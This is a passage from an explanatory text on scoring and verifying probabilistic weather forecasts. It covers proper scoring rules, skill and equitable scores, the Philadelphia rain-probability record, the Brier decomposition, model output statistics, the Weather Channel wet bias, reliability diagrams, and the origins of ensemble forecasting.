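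The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for events that a forecaster thought very unlikely. If an event happens after a forecast of 0.01% rather than 1%, the Brier score is hardly any worse (0.9998 against 0.980), but the logarithmic score doubles from 6.6 to 13.3 bits. Machete shows that the logarithmic score also generally penalises errors towards uncertainty less than equal errors towards overconfidence. If the true chance is 90%, forecasts of 85% and 95% have the same expected Brier score, but the expected logarithmic score is slightly better for 85% (0.485 bits against 0.499).

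### Scores for ordered outcomes and quantities

Neither score accounts for the order of the outcomes. If a forecaster divides tomorrow's rainfall into light, moderate and heavy, and the rain turns out to be light, it makes no difference whether the rest of the probability was on moderate or heavy. In 1969 Edward Epstein published the ranked probability score, which does account for order. For each boundary between categories, it calculates the Brier score of the forecast probability that the outcome will be below that boundary, then adds these scores together. With two categories there is only one boundary, so the result is the ordinary Brier score.

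*A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) compares three forecasts of a wind farm's output in five bands, from lowest to highest. The output falls in the middle band, to which all three gave 60%. With every score expressed so that lower is better, the results are:

| Probabilities for the five bands | Logarithmic score (bits) | Brier score (0 to 2 scale) | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
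| 10%, 10%, 60%, 10%, 10% | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0%, 20%, 60%, 20%, 0% | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 20%, 0%, 60%, 0%, 20% | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The logarithmic score is the same for all three forecasts. The first has the best Brier score because it spreads the remaining 40% most evenly, and the other two have equal Brier scores. Only the ranked probability score distinguishes the second forecast from the third, because it takes into account how far the remaining probability is from the correct band. In the second forecast it is in the next band, and in the third it is as far away as possible.

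For a quantity such as temperature, the boundaries can be as close together as one likes. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*y*) − *H*(*y*))² d*y*

Here *F*(*y*) is the forecast probability of a value at or below *y*, and *H*(*y*) is 1 if the observed value was at or below *y* and 0 if it was not. Suppose the forecast for the afternoon is a bell curve centred on 20°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, and the temperature reaches 23°C. The forecast gave a 69% chance of a temperature at or below 21°C. The temperature was higher, so the Brier score at that threshold is 0.69², or about 0.48. Integrating the Brier score over all thresholds gives a CRPS of 1.99°C.

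The score is in degrees because it adds up differences over a range of temperatures. For a single-value forecast, it equals the size of the error, so the CRPS can compare such a forecast with a full distribution. A forecast of 20°C would have scored 3°C on this occasion, worse than the bell curve. If the temperature had been 20°C, that forecast would have scored 0 and the bell curve 0.47°C.

### What all proper scores have in common

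Gneiting and Raftery proved that, under mild conditions, every proper score has the same underlying structure. This is easiest to see for a yes-or-no event. An honest forecaster's expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of the event. Plotted against *p*, it forms an arch that rises from 0 to 0.25 in the middle and returns to 0. If the forecast stays at 30% while the true chance varies, the expected score is 0.49*p* + 0.09(1 − *p*), or 0.09 + 0.4*p*, a straight line. The line touches the arch at *p* = 0.3 and lies above it everywhere else. At *p* = 0.5, for example, the line is at 0.29 and the arch at 0.25. Every other forecast has its own line, which touches the arch only where the forecast is correct, so honesty always gives the lowest expected score.

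By the theorem, a score is proper if and only if its lines touch such an arch in this way. Any other arch that curves downwards throughout also produces a strictly proper score, and one with straight stretches produces a proper score that allows ties. Gneiting and Raftery count higher scores as better, so their curves are upside down (convex). *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the result to McCarthy, who in 1956 described the proper scores for a finite number of outcomes. Hendrickson and Buehler extended this to density forecasts in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery extended it to probability forecasts of almost any kind.

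There are infinitely many arches, and therefore infinitely many proper scores. The choice among them can depend on who uses the forecasts. The builder with the unfinished roof should act when the chance of rain is above 12.5%, and other users have other thresholds. Schervish showed in 1989 that a proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of the losses of users with different thresholds who act on the forecast. The weights differ from score to score. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives the most weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which belong to people who act on a very small chance or only on near certainty.

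### Should near misses count?

The longest-running dispute about proper scores concerns locality. A score is local if it depends only on the probability, or density, that the forecast gave to what happened. In 1979 the statistician José Bernardo showed that the logarithmic score is essentially the only score that is smooth, proper and local. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) notes that this result requires more than two possible outcomes. With only two, the probability of one determines the probability of the other, so every score is local.

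Bernardo thought that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability they gave to values very close to the truth. On this view, it doesn't matter how a forecaster distributed the rest of the probability, because none of those other values occurred. Many atmospheric scientists disagree. If a river peaks at 4.1 metres, they would prefer a forecast concentrated around 4 metres to one divided between 2 metres and 6.

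One pair of forecasts can test both positions. Du compares a bell curve that is too wide with one that is too narrow by the same factor. Suppose that both forecasters expect a minimum of 4°C on a spring night, and that the actual minimum varies around this value with a standard deviation of 2°C. The cautious forecaster states a standard deviation of 4°C and the confident one states 1°C. Their expected scores, and the chance of frost that each forecast implies, are:

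| Forecast | Logarithmic score (bits) | CRPS | Chance of 0°C or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 3.51 | 1.31°C | 16% |
| Confident | 4.21 | 1.22°C | 0.003% |
| Correct | 3.05 | 1.13°C | 2.3% |

The correct forecast does best on both scores, as it must if they are strictly proper. But the cautious forecaster comes second on the logarithmic score, while the confident one comes second on the CRPS. More data would not change these rankings, because they are based on long-run averages.

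The case for the cautious forecaster is that the confident one is surprised so often. About a third of nights fall outside the confident forecaster's 95% range, and the cautious forecaster typically gives 1.6 times as much density to the temperature that occurs. But the confident forecaster's surprises are mostly small in degrees, and the cautious forecaster puts a lot of probability on temperatures that almost never occur.

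Which error matters more depends on the user. Suppose the chance of frost is 2.3% each night. A fruit grower who can protect a crop for a tenth of its value should not do so, but would do so every night if they followed the cautious forecast. A second grower, who can protect a crop for a hundredth of its value, should do so, but would not if they followed the confident forecast. If the crops are equally valuable, the first grower's mistake costs about six times as much per night on average. But the second grower's mistake means losing the whole crop on about one night in 44, so the average cost is a poor guide if that loss would ruin the grower.

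Du has two further objections to the CRPS, one of which is that it does not really reward near misses. Du's example uses forecasts with two peaks. In a simpler version, one forecaster says that the temperature will be either 6°C or 14°C, and another says either 10°C or 20°C, both with equal probabilities for the two values. The temperature turns out to be 10°C. The first forecaster gave no probability to any temperature less than four degrees away, whereas the second gave 50% to the exact value. But the first gets the better (lower) CRPS, 2.0°C against 2.5°C. For a given forecast, the CRPS is lowest when the outcome is at the median, even if the forecast has a gap there.

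The other objection is that the CRPS depends on the units. The power in the wind is proportional to the cube of its speed, so a forecast of one is also a forecast of the other. In one of Du's examples, when the observed speed is between 11.5 and about 11.9, the CRPS ranks one forecaster higher for speed and another higher for power. The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores stays the same under any such conversion.

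A practical weakness of the logarithmic score, however, is that a single outcome the forecaster called impossible makes the average infinite, no matter how good the other forecasts were. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) notes that the CRPS stays finite in this case and is therefore less sensitive to occasional misguided forecasts. In the air-pressure study, the logarithmic score required the largest factor, 2.41, partly because the five model runs sometimes agreed almost exactly and were all wrong. The factor had to be large enough to cover those cases, so it was larger than the CRPS required for the rest. Supporters of the logarithmic score can reply that a forecaster who calls something impossible deserves a heavy penalty when it happens. That is a good argument when the forecast is a person's stated belief, but a weaker one when a gap in the forecast arises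 because a model was run only five times.

*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), a guide to scoring software, suggests that sensitivity to distance may be desirable in most settings that involve decisions. *Asymmetric Penalties* adds that scores derived from actual decisions are often not local, and that users can weight the CRPS towards the thresholds they care about without making it improper. The growers' needs support this view, since they need to know the chance of frost, not the density at a particular temperature. The logarithmic score is the natural choice for deciding which of two forecasters has the better evidence behind them. Du recommends always including it, which does not rule out reporting the CRPS as well. If the two scores rank the forecasts differently, that is a sign that the better forecast depends on its use.

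### How a skill score can lose propriety

Weather services usually publish skill scores, which measure the fractional improvement over a baseline. If *B* is the forecaster's Brier score and *B*ref is the baseline's, the skill score is 1 − *B*/*B*ref. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (2008) that the skill score stays proper if the baseline comes from separate records, such as the previous 30 years. *B*ref is then a fixed number, and dividing by it doesn't reward hedging. But many evaluators use the frequency of rain in the same sample they are scoring. The outcomes then affect the baseline as well, and forecasters can improve their expected score by stating probabilities they don't believe.

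Suppose a forecaster has made nine of ten forecasts, with one wet day so far, and thinks there is a 50% chance of rain on the last day. If it rains, the sample has two wet days in ten and the baseline score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it stays dry, the baseline score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. An error on the last day is therefore divided by a smaller number, and counts for more, if the day is dry. The forecast with the best expected skill score is 36%, lower than the 50% the forecaster believes.

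The incentive to hedge soon fades as the sample grows. With 100 wet days in the first 999, the best final forecast would be 49.8%. Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from hedging becomes negligible in large samples, so hedging is mainly a concern for short trials and rare events.

*Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019), which came out of a project on evaluating forecasts for insurers, makes three broader criticisms. The first is that forecasters usually can't achieve a perfect score. If the chances on those days really were 10%, 30% and 70% given everything that anyone could observe, no forecaster could have expected to do better than the graded forecaster's skill score of 0.34, even though that score seems to leave room for two-thirds of the possible improvement.

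Wheatcroft's second criticism is that skill scores are biased in small samples. If two systems predict a temperature with independent errors of the same typical size, a fair comparison should average zero. But the expected skill score based on squared errors is −2/(*N* − 2) for *N* forecasts, which is −0.25 for ten forecasts and about −0.02 for a hundred. The bias arises because the baseline's average error is in the denominator, so the score falls more when that error happens to be small than it rises when the error happens to be large. Wheatcroft found similar biases in simulations with the Brier and logarithmic scores. A test based on skill scores will therefore find the baseline superior too often.

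The third criticism is that a skill score makes an improvement in the logarithmic score harder to interpret. A skill score of 0.25 is easy to understand when the average error falls from 4°C to 3°C. But an improvement of one bit in the logarithmic score already means that the probability of what happened has typically doubled, and dividing the improvement by the baseline's score removes that meaning. A density forecast also has no finite perfect score to measure against. Wheatcroft recommends reporting the plain difference between the two scores, which is unbiased and keeps its units.

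This works well when both systems forecast the same events. It does not allow fair comparisons between places where the weather is not equally predictable, and meteorologists began using skill scores to make those comparisons. An improvement of 0.02 in the Brier score is large in a desert, where always giving the climatological chance of rain might score 0.03, but modest where it rains on half the days. A skill score makes some allowance for this, but it assumes that the baseline captures the difference in difficulty.

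### Equitable scores

A score is equitable if every constant forecast has the same expected score when outcomes follow the climatology. Random guesses then get that score too. Peirce's measure for Finley's tornado forecasts is equitable, since a forecaster who always predicts a tornado and one who never does both score 0. The Brier score is not equitable, because where it rains on 30% of days, always saying 30% scores 0.21 and always saying 90% scores 0.57, though neither forecast distinguishes rainy days from dry ones.

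Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that a score for yes-or-no events cannot be both proper and equitable if it averages the results of separate forecasts and changes smoothly with the stated probability. If a forecaster knows only the climatology and believes the chance of the event is 30% every day, a strictly proper score must give a constant forecast of 30% a better expected score than any other constant forecast. An equitable score must give all constant forecasts the same expected score. They considered propriety the more fundamental requirement, and equitability largely irrelevant for probability forecasts.

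Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, avoided this result by using scores that are not smooth. In the simplest of these, the penalty depends only on the outcome and on whether the forecast is above the climatological frequency. If that frequency is 30%, a forecast above 30% receives a penalty of 0.3 when the day is dry and none when it is wet. A forecast of 30% or below receives a penalty of 0.7 when the day is wet and none when it is dry. Every constant forecast has an expected penalty of 0.21, so the score is equitable. It is also proper, because a forecaster who believes the chance is above 30% does best to say so.

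But the score is not strictly proper, which is a serious weakness. Forecasts of 31% and 99% always receive the same score, so exaggerating from one to the other neither helps nor hurts the forecaster. Taggart and Loveday also dispute the usual description of equitability as equal treatment for all "unskilled" forecasts. They prefer to describe these as forecasts with "no discrimination", because always saying 30% is reliable, while always saying 90% is not. If reliability is part of skill, the two should not score the same.

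Equitable scores are regularly used for forecasts without probabilities. One, the Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space (SEEPS), is widely used to judge rainfall forecasts from weather models, including those based on machine learning. It sorts rainfall into dry, light and heavy, and the boundary between light and heavy depends on the local climate. Taggart and Loveday imagined a band of showers crossing nine places, from very dry to very wet, with the same 65% chance of rain and the same average of 2.9 mm in each. A forecaster would get the best expected SEEPS score by predicting more than about 6 mm in the driest places and less than 0.2 mm in the wettest. The score has to reward correct forecasts of rain in a desert heavily to stop a constant forecast of "dry" from doing well there, and the reward is so large that predicting too much rain improves the expected score.

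## What decades of rain forecasts show

From 1 February 1963 to 31 January 1965, the Weather Bureau's forecasters in Philadelphia gave a probability of rain for each 12-hour period ahead. The record is short enough to work through by hand, which makes it a good example of how standard verification tools work on real forecasts. Much larger, later archives confirm some of the Philadelphia findings.

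### Two years in Philadelphia

Forecasters gave the probability of measurable precipitation at Philadelphia's International Airport, mostly in steps of 10%, with some finer steps near 0% and 100%. Stallard tabulated 1,462 forecasts for the period 12 to 24 hours after the latest weather map, two for each day of the trial. Precipitation followed 262 of them, or 18%.

| Forecast chance of rain | Forecasts | Wet periods | Observed frequency |
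|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% (average about 98%) | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| 90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| 80% | 35 | 28 | 80% |
| 70% | 32 | 22 | 69% |
| 60% | 61 | 37 | 61% |
| 50% | 23 | 12 | 52% |
| 40% | 49 | 18 | 37% |
| 30% | 67.5 | 22 | 33% |
| 20% | 157 | 30.5 | 19% |
| 10% | 197.5 | 20.5 | 10% |
| Below 10% (average 2%) | 781 | 22 | 3% |

The half-forecasts arise because Stallard divided the few forecasts of 15% and 25% equally between the categories on either side.

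A reliability diagram plots each row of the table as a point, with the forecast probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. Perfectly reliable forecasts lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means it rained less often than forecast, and a point above means it rained more often. Most diagrams also include a small bar chart of how often the forecaster used each probability, because a point based on 781 forecasts is stronger evidence than one based on 18.

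The diagram also has a horizontal line at 18%, the overall frequency of rain. All the points would lie on this line if the forecasts did not separate wet periods from dry ones at all. The line of no skill runs halfway between the horizontal line and the diagonal. If a point is on the diagonal's side of the no-skill line, the observed frequency was closer to the forecast than to 18%, so those forecasts scored better than a constant forecast of 18% would have.

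Philadelphia's points lie almost on the diagonal from 10% to 80%. Some of this agreement must be luck. With only 23 forecasts of 50%, even a perfectly reliable forecaster would typically miss by about ten percentage points, and the office missed by two. In all eight of those categories, the gap was less than half what would be typical for a perfectly reliable forecaster. The clearest departure from the diagonal is at the highest probabilities, where the forecasters were somewhat too sure of rain.

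### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.090, but a forecaster can't tell from that number whether to work on reliability or on telling wet periods from dry ones. Frederick Sanders, who ran the forecasting exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a way to measure the two separately, and Stallard used it in Philadelphia.

Take all the occasions with the same forecast *f*, and let *o* be the fraction of them that were wet. Their average Brier score is

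(*f* − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*)

The first term penalizes unreliability. The second is the penalty that would remain if the forecast had exactly matched the group's observed frequency. For the 60% forecasts, *o* is 0.607, so the first term is 0.00004 and the second is 0.239. Almost all of this group's penalty comes from its mix of wet and dry periods. Averaged over all the groups, Sanders's two terms are 0.0004 and 0.0895.

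The second part still combines the forecaster's work with the difficulty of the local weather. In 1973 Allan Murphy divided it again. If *ō* is the overall frequency of rain, a constant forecast of *ō* would score *ō*(1 − *ō*). Sorting the occasions into groups lowers this by the average squared distance between the groups' frequencies and *ō*. The full decomposition, with *n* forecasts in each group and *N* in total, is

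Brier score = Σ*n*(*f* − *o*)²/*N* − Σ*n*(*o* − *ō*)²/*N* + *ō*(1 − *ō*)

Meteorologists call the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. The first name is awkward because a small reliability term means good reliability. The uncertainty term depends only on the weather.

For example, rain followed 82.9% of the 41 forecasts of 90%, so this group adds 41 × (0.90 − 0.829)², or about 0.2, to the reliability sum and 41 × (0.829 − 0.179)², or about 17.3, to the resolution sum. Over all eleven groups, the sums are 0.53 and 84.1. Dividing them by the total of 1,462 forecasts gives a reliability term of 0.0004 and a resolution term of 0.0575. Uncertainty is 0.179 × 0.821, or 0.147. The score is therefore 0.0004 − 0.0575 + 0.147, or about 0.090.

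Forecasts of 60% or more supplied about 70% of the resolution, although they made up 13% of all forecasts. Forecasts below 10% supplied another 21% of the resolution. The many forecasts of 20% added almost nothing, because rain followed them about as often as it fell overall.

The same calculation explains why the hypothetical forecaster who gave only 0% or 100% barely improved on a constant forecast. That forecaster's resolution was also 0.058, but a reliability term of 0.048 cancelled most of the gain.

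Stallard's counts for later periods show how the forecasts deteriorated with time:

| Hours after the weather map | Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–24 | 1,462 | 0.0004 | 0.058 | 0.147 | 0.090 | 39% |
| 24–36 | 1,462 | 0.0014 | 0.035 | 0.147 | 0.113 | 23% |
| 36–48 | 731 | 0.0037 | 0.018 | 0.145 | 0.131 | 10% |

Skill here means the improvement over always forecasting the frequency of rain in the same sample. Resolution fell by more than two-thirds as the lead time grew by 24 hours, while the reliability term stayed small. Even a perfectly reliable forecaster would have a reliability term of about 0.002 in the last row by chance, so the apparent decline in reliability may be mostly noise. The forecasters seem to have recognized that they knew less at longer lead times, since they gave a 60% chance or more on 13%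 of occasions at 12 to 24 hours but on only 5% at 36 to 48 hours.

Stallard's own figures for the improvement on climatology were 41%, 33% and 5%. They match the result of calculating a percentage for each category and then averaging those percentages, a method that gives odd results when a category is nearly empty. The office issued only one forecast of 90% for 36 to 48 hours ahead, and the period stayed dry. That forecast scored −1,925% and lowered the average for all 731 forecasts from about 8% to 5%.

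The choice of rain gauge affected the scores too. For five months Stallard also compared forecasts with reports from ten stations between Baltimore and Newark, using a slightly different definition of rain. Measured this way, the improvement on climatology rose from 40% to 55%. He thought that checking forecasts at one point inevitably made their resolution look poor, since a single gauge is either wet or dry. But the average of ten stations is also easier to predict, and the higher score doesn't make the forecasts more useful to someone who wants to know about rain at one address.

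### Reading the table in both directions

Each forecast in Philadelphia belongs to one of eleven categories and has one of two outcomes, so 22 counts describe the whole record. Dividing each count by the total gives the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, which is the share of occasions with each combination. In 1987 Murphy and Robert Winkler based a general framework for verification on this distribution. It contains all the information needed to calculate the Brier score and its three parts and to draw the reliability diagram.

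The framework describes two ways to divide the joint distribution. One is to start with the forecast and measure how often rain followed, as in a reliability diagram. Murphy and Winkler called this the calibration–refinement factorization, where refinement is how often the forecaster used each probability.

The other, the likelihood–base rate factorization, groups forecasts by the weather that followed. At 12 to 24 hours ahead, 52% of Philadelphia's wet periods followed a forecast of 60% or more, compared with 4% of the dry ones. At 36 to 48 hours, the figures were 18% and 3%. This grouping makes missed rain easy to see. About 8% of the wet periods at the shorter range followed a forecast below 10%, even though the reliability diagram shows those low forecasts to be almost perfectly calibrated. It rained after only 3% of them, but there were so many that this still produced 22 wet periods.

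In *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts*, Murphy and Winkler (1992) objected to the habit of reducing the joint distribution of forecasts and observations to a few overall measures. Two forecasters can have the same Brier score for different reasons, and only the full distribution can show how each might improve. However, it ignores the order of the forecasts and pools every season and weather situation, unless the analyst makes a separate table for each. Separate tables have fewer cases in each cell, and *Common Verification Methods*, a chapter of a verification manual, warns against drawing more conclusions than the sample can support.

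### National records and the computer's forecasts

From the late 1960s the national programme supplied enough forecasts to check whether Philadelphia's result held elsewhere. *Statistics in Hydrometeorological Forecasting* (Glahn, 2013) reports that the forecasts of 1967–68 were quite reliable across the country except at high probabilities, where rain came less often than forecast, as it had in Philadelphia. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reviews routine forecasts and special trials and concludes that forecasters can produce reliable probabilities by judgement.

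By 1980 the Weather Service had about 12,000 rain forecasts to check for a single half-year. Wilks calculates that a sample of this size leaves an uncertainty of only about 2.5 percentage points in how often rain follows a forecast of a given probability. For the country as a whole, the archive settled the doubts Epstein raised in 1966 about how literally to take a stated 50%. It is weaker evidence about any one forecaster, because the Weather Bureau kept no national records on individuals, and some forecasters could have been overcautious while others were overconfident, with their errors offsetting each other.

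By then forecasters also faced competition from computers. Since the 1950s, computer models had predicted changes in pressure, wind and temperature across large regions, but they did not directly give the chance of rain at a particular gauge. Statisticians first estimated that chance with a method called "perfect prog". They used past observations to derive a formula relating rain at a station to conditions in the upper air, then applied it to the conditions that a model predicted. The method assumed those predictions were perfect, so the same predicted conditions gave the same chance of rain whether they were for tomorrow or for a distant day.

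The alternative, model output statistics (MOS), derives the formula from the model's own past forecasts. A regression finds the combination of the model's predictions that best fits the past outcomes, coded as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. The formula therefore corrects for a model that is usually too moist. If the model's forecasts for three days ahead are only weakly related to the outcomes, the regression gives them little weight, and the probabilities stay close to climatology. The Weather Service issued its first national MOS rain probabilities on 1 January 1972.

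Murphy compared human and MOS forecasts after MOS had been running for about a decade. The human forecasts were generally more skilful 12 to 24 hours ahead, but the two were about equal at 36 to 48 hours. The MOS forecasts had also improved at least as quickly over the decade, and for cloud amount they were better at every range. The two sets of forecasts were not independent, because the forecasters looked at the MOS figures before choosing their own. They added something to the MOS forecasts at short range but, by this measure, little or nothing at longer range.

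### The wet bias

Private companies later brought rain probabilities to a much larger audience. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, recorded the forecasts on the channel's website each day for 14 months from November 2004. They checked about 169,000 of these forecasts, which covered 42 places in the United States up to nine days ahead.

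The same-day forecasts gave rain an average chance of 23%, but it rained on only 18% of occasions. This overstatement is known as the wet bias. Most of it came from low forecasts. The site gave a 20% chance on 4,930 occasions, and it rained on just 5.5% of them. Forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated. The bias was worse from April to September, when the average same-day forecast was 26% and the frequency of rain was 18%, than from October to March, when the figures were 21% and 18%.

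This large error had surprisingly little effect on the overall score. The same-day forecasts had a skill of 36%, whereas a sample of Weather Service forecasts from the 1970s had averaged about 31% over all ranges. In Murphy's decomposition, an error of 14.5 percentage points is squared and weighted by the share of forecasts affected, here 28%, so it adds only 0.006 to the Brier score. Correcting it would have raised the skill to about 40%.

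The error matters more to someone who acts on a low probability of rain. The builder with the unfinished roof would spend $100 to cover it after a forecast of 20%, because that is above the builder's threshold of 12.5%. If the true chance is 5.5%, the expected damage to a bare roof is $44 (5.5% of $800), so the builder wastes an average of $56 each time.

The forecasts for eight and nine days ahead were worse than climatology, with skills of −12% and −8%. Nearly a quarter of the eight-day forecasts gave a 60% chance of rain, and almost none gave 50%. Whatever probability the site gave nine days ahead, it rained between 12% and 32% of the time, so reliable forecasts would have stayed within that range. Forecasts have lower resolution when forecasters can't see far ahead, but they can still be reliable, because forecasters can always move them closer to climatology. Philadelphia's forecasters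 had done this by judgement, and MOS did it by regression.

Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, repeated the exercise with almost 13 million forecasts for 734 stations, made between November 2008 and October 2010. They included the Weather Service, The Weather Channel and a smaller company, CustomWeather. For the first two, which both forecast 12-hour periods, the skills were:

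| Days ahead | Weather Service, Oct–Mar | Weather Channel, Oct–Mar | Weather Service, Apr–Sep | Weather Channel, Apr–Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| 2 | 41% | 37% | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | 33% | 27% | 22% | 20% |

The Weather Channel's forecasts covered 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. local time everywhere, while the Weather Service's forecast period started earlier in the day further west. In the Northeast, where the two periods coincided, the Weather Service still did better, with 50% against 44% for forecasts made one day ahead in the colder months. The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts in those months still overestimated the chance of precipitation, averaging 25% when the observed frequency was 22%.

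The Weather Service's forecasts appeared to underestimate the chance of rain. Its three-day forecasts in the warmer months gave an average chance of 16%, but it rained 22% of the time. Some of this bias comes from the website's display rules. The website did not display a chance of 0% and seldom displayed 10%, and Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as zero, as they thought most readers would.

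CustomWeather stated probabilities of rain to the nearest 1%, and even one-point differences tended to be informative. In most cases, at least up to six days ahead, rain followed a given probability more often than it followed the probability one point lower.

Philadelphia is in the Northeast, so the new archive gives a rough idea of how much forecasts improved in 45 years. Philadelphia's skill for the daytime of the second day ahead was 10% in 1963–65. In 2008–10 the Weather Service's skill for the Northeast was 43% in the colder months and 32% in the warmer ones. The comparison is imperfect, partly because pooling stations with different climates can raise a skill score, but that is unlikely to account for so large a gap. Nearly all the improvement must have come from resolution, because even perfect reliability would have raised Philadelphia's skill by less than three percentage points.

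### Noise in the diagram

Reliability diagrams are easy to misread because their shape can change with how the analyst groups the forecasts into bins. Binning is necessary when forecasts can take any value between 0 and 1, as computer forecasts usually do. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, showed the problem with 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, in the summer of 2016. They drew the diagram for one forecasting method with nine, ten and eleven equal bins, and the three versions looked very different. The ten-bin version had a sharp spike at a forecast of about 25% because that bin held few forecasts.

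Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, proposed adding consistency bars, which show how far each point might stray by chance. The analyst assumes that every forecast probability is correct, simulates the outcomes many times, and marks the range in which most of the simulated frequencies fall. In Philadelphia, a 95% bar would run from about 30% to 70% for the 23 forecasts of 50%, and from about 6% to 14% for the nearly 200 forecasts of 10%. A point outside its bar is evidence of unreliability, but the deviation of a point inside its bar may simply be due to a lack of data.

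The bars usually assume that the outcomes are independent. But wet days come in spells, and neighbouring stations share them, so the true range is often wider than the bars show. Most of the Weather Service's probabilities in 2008–10 failed a similar test of calibration, partly because with hundreds of thousands of forecasts even trivial errors are detectable. The analyst still has to judge whether an error is big enough to matter.

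Even with the bars, someone has to choose where to put the bins. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, published by Dimitriadis and colleagues in 2021, describes a method that uses the data to set the number and widths of the bins, assuming only that a higher forecast should never mean a lower chance of rain. The procedure, called isotonic regression, starts with each distinct forecast value in its own group. If it rained less often in one group than in the group with the next lower forecasts, the procedure merges the two. It repeats this until the observed frequencies never fall as the forecasts rise, and the remaining groups become the bins.

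Philadelphia's forecasts for 36 to 48 hours show the method at work:

| Forecast | Forecasts | Wet periods | Observed frequency | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% (average 4%) | 285 | 20 | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 190.5 | 30 | 16% | 16% |
| 20% | 123.5 | 25.5 | 21% | 21% |
| 30% | 46 | 15.5 | 34% | 33% |
| 40% | 30 | 10 | 33% | 33% |
| 50% | 16 | 5 | 31% | 33% |
| 60% | 27 | 14 | 52% | 52% |
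| 70% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 69% |
| 80% | 2 | 2 | 100% | 69% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 69% |

Forecasts of 30%, 40% and 50% merge into one group, because rain followed all three about a third of the time. The top three also merge, so the failed forecast of 90% no longer produces a point at zero. These merges reduce the ten categories to six. Stallard had reached a similar conclusion without the algorithm. He thought the average forecaster could not distinguish steps of 10% above a probability of 40% at this range, and recommended steps of 20% instead.

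The merged frequencies also give a new version of Murphy's decomposition. The original is exact only when all the forecasts in a group are identical, and its terms change with the choice of bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare the actual score with the score the merged frequencies would have received, and call the difference miscalibration. At Niamey, miscalibration was 0.066 for the forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which were based on 52 runs of a computer model. The term that corresponds to resolution was smaller, at 0.044, so the forecasts scored worse than a constant forecast of the local frequency. A purely statistical method did better on both terms, with miscalibration of 0.017 and resolution of 0.056.

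Isotonic regression assumes that rain never becomes less frequent as the forecast probability rises. This is reasonable, but it can hide a real fault. In 2008–10, rain followed The Weather Channel's one-day forecasts of 70% on 84% of occasions, more often than it followed forecasts of 80%. Isotonic regression would merge the two groups and remove the reversal from the diagram. Such a reversal is almost certainly noise in a sample of 86 forecasts, but in an archive of millions it may reflect a fault in how the company produces its forecasts, so an analyst should also look at the unmerged frequencies.

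### Causes and benefits

Even a perfect reliability diagram would not show how the Philadelphia forecasters became reliable. They may have learned from experience, from the statistics they kept or from colleagues, and the trial had no comparison group working under other conditions. After 1972, it became even harder to separate forecasters' judgement from the MOS figures available to them.

Archived forecasts don't show what caused the wet bias. Bickel and Kim got their likely explanation from Bruce Rose, a meteorologist at The Weather Channel. Instead of setting low probabilities directly, the company's forecasters changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software adjusted the numbers to match. The software seems to have treated all probabilities below 30% as equally "dry". The company deliberately avoided 50% because it believed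 people would take the figure as an admission of ignorance.

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three kinds of goodness. Consistency is agreement between the forecast and what the forecaster believes, quality is agreement between the forecast and the weather, and value is the benefit to people who use the forecast. Researchers can measure quality from archives. A proper score encourages consistency, but researchers can't check it from archives, which contain only what forecasters said.

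An archive of forecasts can be used at most to estimate their potential value. Suppose the builder had faced the same costs in each of Philadelphia's 1,462 periods. Covering the roof every time would have cost $146,200. Covering it only when the forecast was 20% or more would have cost about $82,000, including rain damage at other times, which is 44% less. Stallard's tables record only the forecasts and the rain, not who saw the forecasts or what they did, so they cannot show whether anyone in Philadelphia saved money.

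## Ensembles: forecasts made from many model runs

Model output statistics used regression to turn a single computer run into a chance of rain, allowing for the model's typical errors. But one run gives little sign of whether today's weather is harder to predict than usual. Forecasters now judge this from an ensemble, a set of runs that start from slightly different estimates of the present weather. The weather is more predictable when the runs stay close together than when they soon separate. The share of runs that produce rain gives a first estimate of its probability.

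### Why the starting state matters

A computer forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the atmosphere's current state that combines the latest observations with a short earlier forecast. The analysis always contains errors. In 1963 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz used a model of three equations to show that two nearly identical starting states can develop into completely different ones. *Roots of ensemble forecasting* (Lewis, 2005) traces doubts about forecasting from an imperfect analysis back to Eric Eady in the early 1950s, when computer forecasts were having their first successes. *20 years of ensemble prediction at ECMWF* (Barkmeijer, Källén and colleagues, 2013) reports that Philip Thompson estimated in 1957 that forecasts could be useful up to about a week ahead, and that Lorenz put the limit at about two weeks in 1969.

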